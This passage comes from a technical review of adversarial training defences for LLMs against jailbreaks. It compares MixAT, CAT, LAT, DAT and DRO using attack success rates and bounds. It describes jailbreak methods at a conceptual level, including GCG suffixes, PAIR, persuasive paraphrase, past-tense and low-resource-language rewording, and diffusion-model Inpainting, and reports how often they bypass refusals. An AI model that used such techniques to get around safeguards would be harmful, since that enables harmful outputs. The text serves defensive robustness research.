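$$\mathcal N_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\mathcal R(x)+B(0,\varepsilon)=\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

This puts a ball around every paraphrase. They compare MixAT with two simpler methods. PAP-AT trains on the paraphrases alone, without any shift. DualAT alternates between batches of unshifted paraphrases and batches of CAT's shifted plain requests, so its perturbation set is a union:

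$$\mathcal N_{\text{DualAT}}(x)=\mathcal R(x)\cup B(x,\varepsilon)$$

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. The original request is at 0, its only paraphrase is at 5, and the radius is 1. An attacker finds a weak spot at 5.6.

| Method | Perturbation set | Contains 5.6? |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | everything from −1 to 1 | no |
| PAP-AT | the point 5 | no |
| DualAT | everything from −1 to 1, and the point 5 | no |
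| MixAT | everything from 4 to 6 | yes |

In practice, MixAT also covers the interval from −1 to 1, because some of its batches use the original requests. The formula includes that interval only if a request counts as a paraphrase of itself. In that case, DualAT's set lies entirely inside MixAT's.

The example overstates the advantage for text. The ball around a paraphrase, like the ball around the original prompt, contains almost no other real prompts. If we count only prompts that someone could type, MixAT's set is hardly larger than DualAT's, so any extra protection against text attacks must again come from generalisation beyond the set.

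Research on images had already shown that a model trained to withstand two kinds of attack separately can be less accurate when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained classifiers against pixel noise or small rotations and translations, whichever was worse for each image. On MNIST, the model classified 83.8% of test images correctly when the attacker could choose either attack, but only 62.6% when the attacker could mix a weaker version of each. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

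Mixing two kinds of pixel noise made much less difference, lowering accuracy on CIFAR10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for a linear classifier such a mixture is no stronger than the stronger of the two attacks, whereas noise combined with a rotation can be. A shifted paraphrase seems closer to the second case, because the rewriting moves the prompt to a new position and the shift then makes small adjustments around it. Tramèr and Boneh used combined attacks only for testing, while MixAT trains on them and gives the attacker the full budget for both parts.

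### Whether the shifts add anything to the paraphrases

The failed experiment with SecPO raised the question of whether continuous attacks help once training already includes text attacks. For jailbreaks, the cleanest comparison is between PAP-AT and a version of MixAT with $\alpha=1$, which Dékány and colleagues used to train Zephyr-7B. Both methods train only on paraphrases, and the only difference is the continuous shift that MixAT adds.

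The tests use 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. Besides the plain request and the attacks described earlier, the suite includes AutoDAN, which evolves whole prompts, and a collection of human-written jailbreaks. The ensemble attack success rate (ensemble ASR) is the share of requests for which at least one of these attacks succeeds. All figures are in percent.

| Model | Plain request | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | Ensemble |
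|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP-AT | 17.5 | 2.5 | 15 | 55 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| MixAT, $\alpha=1$ | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

Adding the continuous perturbations made the model much more robust, mostly against attacks that don't resemble PAP paraphrases. Both models answered about 94% of a set of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals, so over-refusal doesn't explain the improvement.

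The SecPO experiment found no such benefit, but it dealt with prompt injection and measured only static attacks.

### Results on four models

The next table gives the ensemble ASR for every method Dékány and colleagues compared on these models, except two that add a defensive prompt. Of the bottom three rows, PAP-AT is a baseline and the other two are their own methods. Where there are several LAT models, the table shows the best one.

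| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| R2D2 | 77.5 | – | – | – |
| CAT | 70 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| LAT | 52.5 | 40 | 75 | – |
| PAP-AT | 77.5 | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| DualAT | 22.5 | 37.5 | – | – |
| MixAT | 15 | 25 | 15 | 7.5 |
| MixAT + GCG | 7.5 | 15 | 5 | – |

CAT and PAP-AT each do so badly on this measure because their weaknesses are nearly opposite. On Llama3, PAIR succeeded against 70% of requests after CAT and 22.5% after PAP-AT, while GCG succeeded against 7.5% and 52.5%, respectively. An attacker who can try both attacks needs only one to work. DualAT covers both weaknesses fairly well by alternating between the two training methods, and MixAT does better still.

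Adversarial training on paraphrases alone (PAP-AT) did little to protect Qwen2.5-32B. PAIR still succeeded 92.5% of the time, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%. MixAT, which combines the same kind of paraphrases with continuous perturbations, reduced PAIR's success rate to 2.5% and AutoDAN's to zero.

LAT is harder to judge. Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce the robustness of the released Llama3 model with the public code, and their own version had an ensemble ASR of 67.5%. The 52.5% on Zephyr comes from a model that training had badly damaged. It scored 22.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

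The text of *MIXAT* gives Zephyr's ensemble ASR as 12.5%, while its main table gives 15%. The per-attack results suggest that the lower figure leaves out the human-written jailbreaks. GCG broke five of the 40 requests, and PAP, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN broke none, so the ensemble ASR for those five attacks is exactly 12.5%. The human-written jailbreaks broke two requests. If GCG also broke one of these, the full suite broke six, or 15%. The 15% figure is therefore the right one to compare with the other methods in the table.

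The results vary more than the abstract suggests when it reports an ensemble ASR below 20% for MixAT and above 50% for earlier defences. MixAT's Llama3 model is at 25%, and the released LAT model, an earlier defence, is at 40%. On Mistral-7B, covered in an appendix, MixAT's ensemble ASR is 52.5%, with PAIR succeeding a quarter of the time and GCG 40% of the time. CAT does much worse on the same model, at 95%, so MixAT's advantage holds even though the absolute level of protection varies a lot. Nobody has explained why Mistral is so much harder to protect than Llama3.1-8B, where MixAT reached 12.5%.

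### How stable the numbers are

The attacks are partly random, so Dékány and colleagues ran five of them three times against the same models. The ensemble ASR on Zephyr was 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% for MixAT, and 70%, 40% and 55% for CAT. The 70% in the main comparison is CAT's worst result, but its best, 40%, is still more than twice MixAT's worst, 17.5%. Three MixAT models trained with different random seeds all had an ASR of 12.5%.

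MixAT did slightly worse on a larger test. This test left out the human-written jailbreaks and GCG, which would have taken six days per model. The remaining attacks had broken none of the 40 requests in the smaller test, but they broke 16 of the 240 (6.7%) in the larger one. CAT's rate fell from 70% to 56.2%. MixAT's zero was partly luck, but the difference between the methods is clearly real.

On 40 harmful requests from a dataset other than HarmBench, the plain request, PAP, TAP and PAIR all failed every time against MixAT. At least one of them succeeded on 15% of requests against PAP-AT and on 50% against a retrained CAT model. These results suggest that the model has not merely learned to recognise HarmBench, whose requests resemble those used to train MixAT.

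The PAP results are less informative about generalisation because MixAT trains on all 40 PAP strategies, and the PAP test uses ten of them. TAP and PAIR are better tests because they generate their own prompts. MixAT also withstood very different attacks, including ones based on computer code and pictures made of text characters, but CAT stopped nearly all of these too, so this robustness can't be attributed to the paraphrases. An attack that filled the prompt with example exchanges succeeded 8% of the time against MixAT on Llama3 and never against CAT.

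GCG remains MixAT's main weakness. On Llama3, GCG succeeded 22.5% of the time against MixAT, three times as often as against CAT. The Zephyr model trained with $\alpha=1$ was trained on no plain requests at all, yet GCG succeeded against it only 2.5% of the time. The weakness is therefore probably not due to MixAT spending only half its batches near plain requests, to which GCG adds its suffix. Suffixes optimised on other models never worked against MixAT on either Zephyr or Llama3, so the weakness may matter mostly for open-weight models, where an attacker can compute gradients on the model itself.

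### How many paraphrases

Dékány and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on Zephyr from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for both MixAT and DualAT. The table shows ensemble ASR in percent for some of these values.

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixAT | 75 | 22.5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| DualAT | 75 | 47.5 | 65 | 22.5 | 15 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

At $\alpha=0$, both methods reduce to CAT with a shorter training schedule, so the shorter schedule isn't what makes MixAT robust. Most of the improvement comes with the first tenth of paraphrases. After that there is no clear trend, and the default of 0.5 is a reasonable middle choice rather than an optimum. The model at 0.6 had the lowest rate, 5%, but this could easily be chance because each value had only one training run.

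MixAT was better than DualAT at nine of the ten settings of $\alpha$ above zero. Averaged over the nine settings from 0.1 to 0.9, its ensemble ASR was 13.9%, compared with 37.8% for DualAT. This average is better evidence than the single comparison at $\alpha=0.5$, where the two methods differ by only three requests.

### Which parts of the attack have to be fresh

Robustness dropped sharply in a static version of MixAT, which generated every attack against the original model instead of the model in training. *MIXAT* reports in its text that the ensemble ASR rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama3, but the corresponding table lists 15% to 25% and 25% to 55%. On Llama3, even the plain request's success rate rose from 0% to 12.5%.

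Probably only the shifts have to be fresh, because PAP doesn't adapt its paraphrases to the model anyway. Another experiment supports this. To deal with GCG, Dékány and colleagues changed the mix of seed prompts to 10% GCG, 45% PAP and 45% plain requests, all with continuous attacks on top. GCG's success rate fell to 2.5% on all three models they tried, but training took several times as long. They then replaced the GCG seeds with ones prepared in advance. The ensemble ASR rose from 7.5% to 15% on Zephyr and fell from 15% to 5% on Llama3, so fixed text did about as well overall. SecPO's saved injections also worked on a model other than the one the search had attacked. Optimised text seems to stay useful as the model changes, while a small shift of the embeddings soon goes out of date.

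Variety among the seeds also matters. GCG strings are strong attacks, but they all leave the request's wording unchanged. When they replaced the paraphrases entirely, GCG rarely succeeded, but PAIR still succeeded 50% of the time on Zephyr and 55% on Llama3. The ensemble ASR was 70% and 67.5%, respectively, much closer to CAT's than to MixAT's.

By contrast, the exact form of the continuous attack mattered little, at least on Zephyr. Halving and doubling the radius both gave an ensemble ASR of 12.5%. Taking twenty smaller steps instead of ten made the model less robust, with an ASR of 32.5%. This fits the earlier finding that CAT gained nothing from searching inside its ball more carefully.

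### Scaling the adapter

Because training changes only the LoRA adapter, its effect is adjustable afterwards. If $W_0$ is one of the original weight matrices and $AB$ is the product of the two small matrices in the adapter, the adjusted weights are

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ restores the original model and $\lambda=1$ gives the trained one. Dékány and colleagues tried values up to 1.5 for MixAT and CAT on Zephyr. Attack success fell as $\lambda$ grew, faster for MixAT than for CAT. Above 1, both models began to refuse too many harmless requests. Between 0.5 and 1, MixAT kept most of its robustness and lost little usefulness.

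In this experiment, MixAT was more robust than CAT at similar settings, and its usefulness was about the same or better throughout. This helps rule out the explanation that MixAT's training simply pushes the model further towards refusal than CAT's does. If that were the only difference, strengthening CAT's adapter should produce similar results to MixAT.

### What MixAT approximates

Dékány and colleagues attribute their results to combined attacks covering more of the space of adversarial prompts. Their direct evidence for this is thin. They compared several attacks on one harmful request, using a separate model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning. The shifted paraphrase was the least similar to the original request, but its similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the unshifted paraphrase. Shifts also don't always improve attacks. In one example, the paraphrase alone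 obtained a harmful answer, but adding a shift made the model repeat the same few words.

The comparisons between trained models are much more convincing. They support the claim that MixAT approximates the local worst case over a wider neighbourhood than CAT does. Both parts of the method are still approximate, because the trainer samples paraphrases without ranking them and stops the gradient search after ten steps.

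Part of MixAT's benefit also comes from training on paraphrases, which is closer to sampling the population of prompts. Hu and colleagues distinguish perturbations tailored to a particular model from failures to cover the data. PAP paraphrases fit the second category more naturally, because PAP writes ordinary text without adapting it to the model. The large improvement from using 10% paraphrases and the failure of GCG seeds to replace them both suggest that much of MixAT's success comes from covering more ways of asking.

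However, MixAT covers only a narrow part of that population. Every seed is either a request from a fixed list or a persuasive rewording of one, based on 40 strategies that people devised in advance. Dékány and colleagues expect adversarially trained models to remain vulnerable to attackers who invent strategies outside the training set. Adding more strategies by hand would help only against those someone had thought of. DAT keeps the continuous attack but samples its seed prompts from a generative model.

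## Training on a generated population of prompts: DAT

Refusal training can fail on requests that involve no optimisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded 100 harmful requests in the past tense. GPT-4o answered 1% of the original requests and 57% of the reworded ones. With 20 rewordings of each request, at least one worked for 88% of the requests. The figure was 65% under a stricter judge, but under that judge GCG suffixes optimised on another model succeeded against GPT-4o only 1% of the time. Rewording also raised the success rate against R2D2, which had been trained on GCG suffixes, from 23% to 98%.

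Translation had exposed a similar weakness a year earlier. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests. The model answered fewer than 1% of them in English, 11% in at least one of four languages with plenty of training data, and 79% in at least one of four languages with little training data.

These rates were measured on models from 2023 and 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones, but they illustrate the kind of failure that DAT is meant to prevent. Hu and colleagues count such failures as approximation error because a past-tense request is an ordinary sentence that the safety training happened not to cover.

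The obvious fix is to add the missing sentences to the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, paired with refusals, and tested it on the other 50. When these examples made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. When they made up 2%, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of borderline requests. This fix only works for weaknesses that someone has already found. DAT instead gets its training prompts from a generative model, in the hope of covering unknown weaknesses.

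### Extra data for image classifiers

Image researchers had tried to improve robustness with more data long before. When Schmidt and colleagues varied the size of the training set for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, then found that the extra images don't need labels. They split the robust risk into an accuracy part and a stability part, which measures whether a prediction stays the same under perturbation and so can be checked without labels.

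The closest precedent for DAT is a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, who generated additional training images with a diffusion model. Hu and colleagues report that this considerably improved robustness.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for two simple kinds of data that additional examples can widen the difference in error on unaltered inputs between an adversarially trained classifier and a standard one. The equivalent worry for a chat model would be its usefulness, not its resistance to jailbreaks.

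### Data-specific and model-specific prompts

Hu and colleagues want to generate one kind of prompt in particular. Let $\tilde q(x)$ be the probability of a prompt in their population, where every prompt comes with a harmful response. A prompt is data-specific if $\tilde q(x)$ is high, which means that the prompt commonly goes with harmful responses in natural text. Different models learn from much the same text, so any model with parameters $\theta$ should give such a prompt roughly its natural probability:

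$$\tilde p_\theta(x)\approx\tilde q(x)$$

Here $\tilde p_{\theta}(x)$ is the sum of $p_\theta(x,y)$ over all harmful responses $y$. A model-specific prompt is unlikely under the natural distribution but likely to trigger harmful responses from one model. It generally fails on other models.

Typically, a past-tense request is data-specific and a GCG suffix is model-specific. Best-of-N is harder to classify. Hu and colleagues list it as model-specific but elsewhere call it "model-unspecific". Its random changes to spelling and capitalisation do not adapt to any model, but they also produce text that people rarely write. The definition combines being natural with working on many models, and a prompt can have one property without the other.

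### Filling in the prompt

Training on data-specific prompts requires samples from $q(x\mid y)$, the distribution of prompts that go with a given response. Most language models can't easily produce these samples because they generate text from left to right. Such a model can score any given prompt using Bayes' rule, since $p(x\mid y)$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. But sampling a prompt from that distribution would require comparing all possible prompts, so attacks such as GCG and PAIR have to search.

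A diffusion language model learns to fill in gaps instead. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one called LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text $x_0$, the trainer draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$. The model sees the remaining text, $x_t$, and predicts all the hidden tokens at once. The loss is

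$$-\,\mathbb E_{t,x_0,x_t}\Big[\frac1t\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\Big]$$

To write new text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds.

The hidden tokens can be anywhere in a text, so the model learns to predict the beginning from the end as well as the end from the beginning. In effect, it learns the joint distribution of prompts and responses. If the trainer fixes a response, say a recipe for pancakes, and leaves the space before it blank, the model might fill in a request for a recipe, a heading from a cookbook or a forum post about breakfast.

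Ordinary chat training seems to remove this ability. When Nie and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA to follow instructions, they hid tokens only in the responses, which trained the model only to predict responses from prompts. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues found in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) that instruction-tuned diffusion models were poor at generating prompts. They used base models instead, as does DAT.

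### Inpainting as an attack

Lüdke and colleagues first used the method as an attack, which they call Inpainting. It searches over prompts that a diffusion model considers natural for a fixed harmful response, and it generates them without access to the target model. If each sampled prompt works with probability $\alpha$, then the chance that at least one of $N$ independent samples works is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^N$$

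With $\alpha=0.002$, an attacker who draws a thousand samples succeeds at least once about 86% of the time. A defence that refuses nearly every sampled prompt can therefore still fail against an attacker who can keep sampling.

The table shows success rates in percent on 100 harmful requests. The GCG and PAIR prompts were developed on Llama-3-8B, and the other columns show how well each attack transferred to the other models. The last two models are adversarially trained versions of Llama-3-8B, and the MixAT model is the version that includes GCG seeds.

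| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-4-mini | LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 70 | 72 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 25 | 66 | 41 | 12 | 0 |
| Best-of-N | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 | 2 |
| Inpainting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 88 |

Inpainting's results against the two defended models are striking, but Inpainting and Best-of-N each had 2,000 attempts per request, while PAIR had 20. A fairer comparison used GPT-5, with 100 attempts per request for each method. Inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests, Best-of-N on 13% and GCG on 4%. Hu and colleagues ran a similar transfer test from Llama-3-8B to five other models, and Inpainting again transferred much better than GCG or Best-of-N.

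This supports the idea that natural prompts transfer, but it is less clear that optimised prompts are model-specific. GCG prompts optimised on Llama worked about as often on Qwen as on Llama, and PAIR's worked more often on Qwen and Phi than on Llama. Some undefended models may be easier to break than others, but either way, how model-specific a prompt is seems to be a matter of degree.

Lüdke and colleagues also tested whether ordinary paraphrases would work as well as Inpainting. A language model without refusal training wrote 2,000 paraphrases of each request. At least one paraphrase worked for 59% of requests against LAT and 20% against MixAT, compared with 98% and 88% for Inpainting. Inpainting, which starts from the response, therefore seems to find prompts that rewording the request does not.

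The exact rates depend on the judge. Inpainting's success rate against MixAT was 88% with StrongREJECT's judge and 45% with HarmBench's. The lower rate is still far above Best-of-N's 1%, but the size of MixAT's weakness is uncertain. Some of the sampled prompts may elicit text that is harmful in a general way but doesn't fulfill the original request.

### From a thousand candidates to sixteen

DAT turns this attack into a source of training data. For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, the trainer does the following:

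1. Fix a harmful response and have LLaDA generate 1,000 prompts that could precede it.
2. Run the target model on each prompt and score the results.
3. Keep the 16 highest-scoring prompts, which gives 1,600 in all.
4. Use these as seed prompts for continuous adversarial training.

In their method section, Hu and colleagues describe the score in step 2 as the probability that the target model gives the fixed harmful response. In their experimental section, the score is the StrongREJECT judge's rating of the answer the model actually gives. The two scores can disagree because a model can give a harmful answer worded quite differently from the fixed response.

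The generated prompts are more varied than those from GCG or Best-of-N. Hu and colleagues used a separate language model to turn each prompt into a vector, then compared the vectors in pairs. The average similarity was 0.178 for the generated prompts, the lowest of the three methods. GCG and Best-of-N are easy to beat on this measure, though, because both leave most of the request's wording in place.

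DAT uses a fixed set of harmful responses, all from HarmBench, so the generator supplies new ways of asking for the kinds of harm that HarmBench already covers.

### The DAT objective

With $D_{\text{harm}}$ for the harmful responses, $D_{\text{ret}}$ for ordinary conversations and $p_0$ for the frozen original model, the objective is

$$\mathbb E_{\hat y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\ x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid\hat y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\Big(\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid e(x)+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_s\mid e(x)+\delta)\Big)\Big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim D_{\text{ret}}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

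The part inside the max is still CAT's away and toward losses. The outer average now runs over prompts $x$ drawn from the diffusion model, instead of CAT's fixed list.

The last term, a KL divergence, replaces CAT's utility loss. It measures how far the trained model's probabilities on ordinary prompts have moved from the original model's, so it trains the model to behave as it did before rather than to reproduce particular responses in the data, as CAT does. Hu and colleagues also removed CAT's cut-offs for the away and toward losses, which they found improved robustness. They made both changes to their CAT baseline too, which keeps the comparison fair.

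DAT's radius is effectively unlimited, so only the number of gradient steps limits the attack (20 for Llama3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B). If $\delta$ can be anything, it can turn the embeddings of any prompt into those of any other prompt of the same length. The formula's true maximum for a given harmful response would then be the same for every starting prompt of that length, and generating new prompts of that length would achieve nothing.

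DAT therefore relies on the search being too short to find the true maximum. Because the search takes only a few steps, different seed prompts lead it to different regions, so the choice of seeds matters. An unlimited radius turns most of the approximation error into optimisation error, which DAT reduces by starting the search in more places.

### The fidelity theorem

Hu and colleagues justify the generator with a theorem. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average robust loss when the prompts come from the diffusion model instead of the natural distribution. The theorem needs two assumptions:

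- The robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$.
- On average over harmful responses, the total variation distance between $q(\cdot\mid y)$ and $p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same prompt. Under these assumptions,

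$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

Both risks average over the same harmful responses, so they can differ only in the distribution of prompts for each response. If two distributions are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, they share all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their probability. The average losses cancel on the shared part. On the rest, the loss could be $M$ under one distribution and $-M$ under the other, so it contributes at most $2M\varepsilon$ to the difference. Averaging this bound over the responses proves the result.

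Suppose $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The two risks then differ by at most $2\times5\times0.1=1$. If training lowers the average loss on generated prompts to $-4$, the population robust risk is at most $-3$.

The proof needs only a bounded loss and does not require the inner search to succeed, so the theorem also holds for the loss that a fixed 20-step search finds. This is the useful way to read the theorem when the radius is unlimited.

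### What the bound leaves out

At $\varepsilon=1$ the bound is 10, which is uninformative because any two averages of numbers between −5 and 5 differ by at most 10. The theorem is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, and nobody has measured $\varepsilon$.

There are two reasons to expect a large value. First, small differences between language models add up over a whole prompt. If two models differ by 5% at every token, their distance over a 50-token prompt can be as high as $1-0.95^{50}\approx0.92$. Second, the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) notes that developers typically filter harmful content out of pre-training data, so a diffusion model's predictions of which prompts precede such content may be especially unreliable.

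Inpainting's success as an attack doesn't settle this, because a generator could attack very well by finding a few prompts that work while missing most of the population. The theorem requires the generator to produce all prompts at roughly their natural frequencies.

Better generators may reduce $\varepsilon$. Lüdke and colleagues compared three base models and found that those trained on more text made stronger attackers. Against MixAT, the success rate was 5% for Dream (trained on 580 billion tokens), 80% for LLaDA, and 88% for a newer LLaDA (trained on 20 trillion). Their claim that this "directly validates" their theory seems too strong. Dream also began as a left-to-right model, so the amount of text may not explain its weak result, and the other two models differ by only 8 points despite a ninefold difference in training text. Diffusion models continue to improve. *Improved Large Language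 Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA with better average scores on standard benchmarks, but this does not show that it also generates better prompts for harmful responses.

Even a perfect generator would leave three differences between the theorem and the training that Hu and colleagues actually ran.

The loss is unbounded because its two terms are logarithms of probabilities, which grow without limit in magnitude as a probability approaches zero. Hu and colleagues say that clipping the loss would satisfy the boundedness assumption, but they removed the cut-offs that CAT used.

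$R_{\text{diff}}$ is an average over every prompt the generator could produce, but the trainer uses only 16 per behaviour. A model could do well on those 16 and badly on the next thousand. This is the distribution gap again, with LLaDA's population in place of the natural one. The harmful responses are also a small sample of all possible ones. DAT has an advantage here because a trainer with spare compute can draw more prompts from LLaDA, but the theorem doesn't establish how many are enough.

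The most serious difference is the filter, because DAT trains only on roughly the top 1.6% of the generator's samples. The distance between any distribution and its own top 1.6% is 0.984, since the other 98.4% of the probability is removed. So even if LLaDA matched natural language exactly, the bound for the filtered prompts would be $2\times5\times0.984=9.84$, barely below the trivial limit of 10. The theorem gives a reason to sample from a good generator, but it guarantees almost nothing about the prompts that DAT uses.

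### Does the filter make the prompts model-specific?

Filtering on the target model is also in tension with the aim of training on data-specific prompts. The generator has no information about the target, but the filter keeps the prompts that work best on it. The top 16 of a thousand fairly natural prompts are likely to include some that work because of that model's quirks. In this respect, DAT's prompts are more closely tailored to the target than MixAT's PAP paraphrases, which are not filtered before training.

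The filtered prompts are probably only mildly tailored to the model used to filter them. Every candidate comes from LLaDA, so the filter can only choose among prompts that LLaDA produces, whereas GCG can build strings that no one would write. The transfer results are also reassuring, although they don't isolate the top 16 candidates out of a thousand. A direct test would compare a model trained on prompts filtered for another model with one trained on prompts filtered for itself. SecPO's experiments suggest that training on another model's prompts could work, because injections optimised against Llama-3.1-8B also helped to protect Qwen.

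A prompt that naturally precedes a harmful response isn't always a harmful request. It could be a headline or a fragment of an innocent question. DAT pairs every generated prompt with a refusal, so training on unfiltered prompts could teach the model to refuse harmless text. The filter should also remove many of these cases, because it keeps only prompts that obtain harmful answers.

In effect, the filter shifts DAT from sampling the population towards searching for its worst part. That may well be a better objective for a defence, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

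### How many prompts, and which ones

Hu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on different numbers of generated prompts per behaviour. As the number rose from 1 to 16, Inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. The models' compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest, many of which look harmful, stayed at around 40%. They gave every model the same number of parameter updates, so the gain probably comes from the variety of the prompts rather than longer training.

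The experiment varied only the number of sampled prompts, keeping the generator and $\varepsilon$ the same in every run. The theorem's bound does not depend on that number, so the results are not evidence for the theorem, although the DAT paper presents them as such. They do support DAT's broader premise that a model trained on more ways of asking resists new ones better. A test of the theorem would hold the number of prompts fixed and vary the generator's quality.

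Another experiment compared the 16 highest-scoring prompts per behaviour with the 16 lowest-scoring from the same thousand. Robustness here means the share of requests on which Inpainting failed, and the models were compared at equal compliance on harmless requests.

| Training prompts per behaviour | Robustness to Inpainting |
|---|---|
| 16 highest-scoring | 78% |
| 1 highest-scoring | 46% |
| 16 lowest-scoring | 39% |

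A single effective prompt helped more than 16 ineffective ones, so the amount of generated text can't explain DAT's results by itself. Hu and colleagues also conclude that the prompts must be data-specific, but the experiment doesn't quite show that, because the scores measure whether a prompt works on the target, not how common it is in natural text. The lowest-scoring prompts fail to obtain a harmful answer even from the undefended model. Some may be unnatural, but others may be natural requests that the model already refuses, and training on those teaches it little.

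The experiments don't include a condition that uses 16 prompts chosen at random from the thousand. This condition would match the theorem most closely and would show how much of DAT's robustness comes from the generator and how much from the filter.

The 22% also doesn't match DAT's main result, where Inpainting succeeds 32% of the time against Llama3-8B. Hu and colleagues say both models trained on the best 16 prompts, but they don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is a different balance between robustness and usefulness, since the main model complied with 46.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with about 40% in the sampling experiment. Chance could also account for some of the difference. The comparisons within each experiment still hold, but 32% is the better estimate for DAT as Hu and colleagues present it.

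All of these results use Inpainting as the test, the same method that generates DAT's training prompts. The test requests come from JailbreakBench instead of HarmBench, so the model has to generalise to new prompts, but not to a very different source of prompts. An attacker could also change the generator. Lüdke and colleagues report that follow-up work has raised Inpainting's success rates by training the diffusion model to prefer harmful prompts.

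DAT is motivated by models' failures on past-tense and translated requests, but its tests include neither. LLaDA may well produce some past-tense prompts, since they are common in ordinary English. It is less likely to produce translated ones, because HarmBench's responses are in English and the text before an English response is nearly always English too.

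## Searching for the worst distribution of attacks

DAT lowers the average loss over prompts from a fixed generator, but attackers don't pick prompts at random. Once they find a kind of prompt that works, they reuse it. Several methods therefore train against a distribution that shifts towards the prompts the current model handles worst.

### Reweighting examples or moving them

DRO replaces the average over the training distribution $P$ with

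$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big]$$

where $\mathcal U$ contains every distribution $Q$ within a stated distance of $P$. The choice of distance determines what the worst $Q$ can contain.

The KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is the average of $\log\big(Q(z)/P(z)\big)$ under $Q$. It is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to an example that has zero probability under $P$. So if $P$ is the empirical distribution of a finite training set, every $Q$ in a KL ball around $P$ can only reweight the training examples, not add new ones.

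The Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of turning $P$ into $Q$ by moving probability from place to place, given a cost $c(z,z_0)$ for moving from $z_0$ to $z$. Here $Q$ can put probability on points that the training set does not contain. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used this distance with a penalty $\gamma$ instead of a fixed radius, which gives

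$$\sup_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]-\gamma W_c(Q,P)\big\}=\mathbb E_{z_0\sim P}\Big[\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}\Big]$$

The two sides are equal because the probability at each point can be moved independently. Under the worst $Q$, the probability at $z_0$ moves to wherever the loss minus the penalty for moving is highest. The search for a worst distribution therefore splits into a separate search around each training example, which is local adversarial training. If the penalty is zero up to a distance $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it, the right-hand side is the objective of Mądry and colleagues.

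In the one-dimensional example for MixAT, the request was at 0, a paraphrase at 5 and a weak spot at 5.6. A KL ball around the two prompts contains only distributions over 0 and 5, whatever its radius, while a large enough Wasserstein ball also allows the paraphrase to move to 5.6.

Sinha and colleagues also proved that when the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, the inner search has a single peak that gradient steps can easily find. A large $\gamma$ keeps the moves short, and their guarantees cover only "small to moderate" robustness. Jailbreaks often need longer moves, since a reworded request can be far from the original in embedding space.

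### Which examples deserve more weight

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) applied DRO to ordinary language modelling in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* and ran into a problem that also matters for adversarial training. A model trained on restaurant and business reviews had a perplexity of 32 on such reviews (lower is better). A model trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43 on reviews, because minimising the average loss favours the more common topic.

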